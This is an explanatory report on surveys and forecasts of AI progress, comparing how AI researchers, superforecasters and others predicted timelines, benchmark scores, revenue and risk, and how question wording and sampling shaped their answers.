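AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date by which researchers gave this a 50% chance barely changed between the first two surveys, although GPT-3 came out in that time. It moved thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months between the second and third surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The 2023 survey invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, but AI Impacts found no sign that this explained the change.

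The researchers' other forecasts changed less. The predicted dates for the 32 specific tasks included in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. In all three surveys, the median researcher gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up more than tenfold within two years of machines outperforming people at everything.

The median probability that AI would cause human extinction, or leave people permanently powerless, also stayed at 5% from 2022 to 2023, or at 10% when the question mentioned losing control of the machines. The share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 48% to 38%. As a group, AI researchers came to expect very capable machines sooner, but did not come to see them as more dangerous. Hinton was not typical of his field, because he drew both conclusions that spring.

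### Twenty years or forty

The 2047 forecast depends a great deal on how AI Impacts asked its question. It randomly assigned researchers to one of two versions. One group estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other estimated the chance of it happening within 10, 20 and 40 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw answers. The median researcher in the first group gave a 50% chance at 20 years, while the median researcher in the second gave 30% at 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40. The two versions therefore produced dates twenty years apart. Nobody knows which wording produces better forecasts, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

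Asking about jobs instead of tasks changed the date even more. AI Impacts asked some of the researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined date was 2116, nearly 70 years later than the date for every task, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

Grace and colleagues do not know the reason. The word "occupations" may have made respondents think of physical work, or of companies actually replacing their staff. Those asked about occupations had also first considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, which may have influenced their answers. Wording matters even more for very small probabilities. In another study, college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed nearly a millionfold depending on whether the researchers had first shown them the odds of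 other unlikely events.

Averaging researchers' answers in years doesn't work, because a few respondents give enormous numbers. The average time until an even chance of automating every occupation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. AI Impacts instead averages the probabilities that researchers gave for each year, though this also gives weight to people with unusual views. If three researchers put the chance of some milestone by 2040 at 2%, 5% and 80%, the average is 29%, but the median is 5%. If they put the chance by a later year at 20%, 95% and 100%, the average is 72% and the median is 95%. The median is therefore lower than the average at first and higher later.

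Adamczewski merged the questions about tasks and occupations and used the median, which gave a 50% chance by 2073. He has little confidence that the median is the better choice and would prefer people to quote a range, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He also found that people have reported the task date much more widely than the occupation date.

The same answers can therefore support a date of 2047, 2073 or 2116. The change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is more reliable than any of these dates, because AI Impacts used the same wording and method in both. The date for occupations also moved earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

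Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and critics suspect that people worried about AI were more willing to answer. AI Impacts responds in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that it paid people to take part. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of very intelligent machines also put the chance of extinction at 5%. AI Impacts did find that researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to answer. They expected machines to outperform people 11 years earlier than the others did, so their lower response rate would make the survey's forecast of that date too late.

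### An unsolved problem in mathematics

The researchers' 2023 forecast of when AI would solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, has already proved badly wrong. They expected AI to need 27 years, until about 2050, to have an even chance of doing so. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024, and its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, sums up the results in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". On this question, though, the date does not seem to have moved closer. The median was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

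OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium problem on the equations of fluid flow in September 2026. Alpöge's proof with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, followed in November. This happened within two years, more than 25 years earlier than the researchers had predicted.

The mathematics question was only one of 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, and it drew attention because the result was so striking. The researchers had predicted a later date for it than for any other task, including folding laundry and wiring a new house. They were wrong about which tasks were hard as well as about the general pace of progress.

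Professional forecasters did only slightly better on this question. In 2025 the institute began a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts' median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

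### What 421 enthusiasts expected of 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began collecting predictions for 2025 from 421 people. Most followed its newsletter or its posts on X, and they were not a representative sample of any larger group. Half expected machines that could do every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. If excitement about AI leads people to overestimate it, this group should have done so. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

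| Question | At the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: extremely difficult mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld: simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
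| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers and technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most of the tests, but they overestimated how well AI would repair software and how much the public would worry. Their largest mistake was underestimating revenue. Many had assumed it would keep doubling or tripling each year, but it grew nearly fivefold. They also started from an outdated revenue figure, though correcting it would have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion.

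They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", and OpenAI did so. Many had doubted that a model could give much help to someone without expert knowledge.

Some participants also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For the five tests, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, so the forecasters judged their uncertainty fairly well. For revenue, only 58% did.

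OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to about 25%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% below the final result, and those made afterwards were about 10% above it.

These results don't show that this group is much better at forecasting than the tournament's participants, because it had to look ahead only one year rather than two or three and had already seen GPT-4 and o1. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were also no better at predicting test scores than those who expected them later, so next year's scores do little to show whose long-range date is right.

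Ajeya Cotra, whose predictions for 2025 had impressed Matthews, came third. She underestimated revenue, and she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores.

### Overtaken before the year was out

Forecasts for 2026 were less accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert on its panel expected the best model to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to Todd, the best score was already 53% by the end of 2025.

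Todd, a panel member and co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had argued since early 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030. He expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% in 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July.

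Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. AI began improving faster in 2024, and because he did not know whether this would last, he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also assumed that test scores rise by a steady number of points a year. But a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just begun to score at all may be close to scoring well.

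Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Todd thinks that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that what they expect within six months usually takes six to eighteen. Events have so far moved at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of extremely fast progress, although the scenario underestimated revenue. Todd's revenue forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion for the leading companies, may be too high. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

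Todd wrote to show that people had underestimated AI, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But the panel's members recorded their answers in advance, so he could not have invented their errors. A broader check will soon be possible, because AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to answer a new set of questions that come due at the end of 2026.

### The same people, nine months later

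AI Impacts recruits respondents separately for each survey, so its results cannot show how many individuals changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute can track individual changes because it questions the same panel more than once. In the summer of 2025, panel members estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. They answered again in April and May 2026, and the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the two sets of answers.

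| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Behind these small shifts, 15% of participants raised their estimate by more than a point, 11% lowered theirs by more than a point, and the other 74% changed theirs by a point or less. Published changes of mind would probably not have shown that nearly as many people lowered their estimates as raised them.

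The superforecasters changed their forecasts the most. In 2022 they expected much slower progress in AI than the experts did, but by the spring of 2026 they expected slightly faster progress. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

The panel's near-term forecasts already looked too cautious. One question concerned METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete with 80% reliability. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

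The panel has had trouble with wording too. Members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match when the time came. The institute then reported the average answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objected that the expected share of the panel choosing a description is different from the probability that it comes true. Somebody who is sure that progress will fall between "moderate" and "rapid", and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid, gives the same answer as somebody who sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will call it rapid. The institute accepted the criticism and revised both its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

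### Reasons, and people without numbers

Group figures show how much views changed, such as the thirteen-year move among AI researchers, but seldom why. The panel's organisers therefore ask for explanations, and the experts wrote more than 460,000 words of them in the first three surveys. On the Millennium problems, members who gave high probabilities often cited a remark by the head of Google DeepMind in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of them. Members who gave low probabilities mostly didn't mention the remark or dismissed it as corporate talk. So part of the disagreement was about whether to believe a company's statement about its own work.

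Results also depend on who is asked. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff, but only 39% of American adults, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Staff see unreleased models, which is a reason to take their expectations seriously, but AI companies also tend to attract people who already expected a lot from the technology.

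Comparing surveys by different organisers is also risky. In 2023 about 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Opinion may well have changed a lot in three years, but the 2023 survey asked what would make respondents optimistic, not what companies should do.

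Such data would not capture the views of many of the best-known critics of AI. Chomsky gave no dates or probabilities in his essay on ChatGPT, so nobody could score it as the institute scored its forecasters. Searle could have given AI Impacts a date as early as 2030 without contradicting his argument about understanding.
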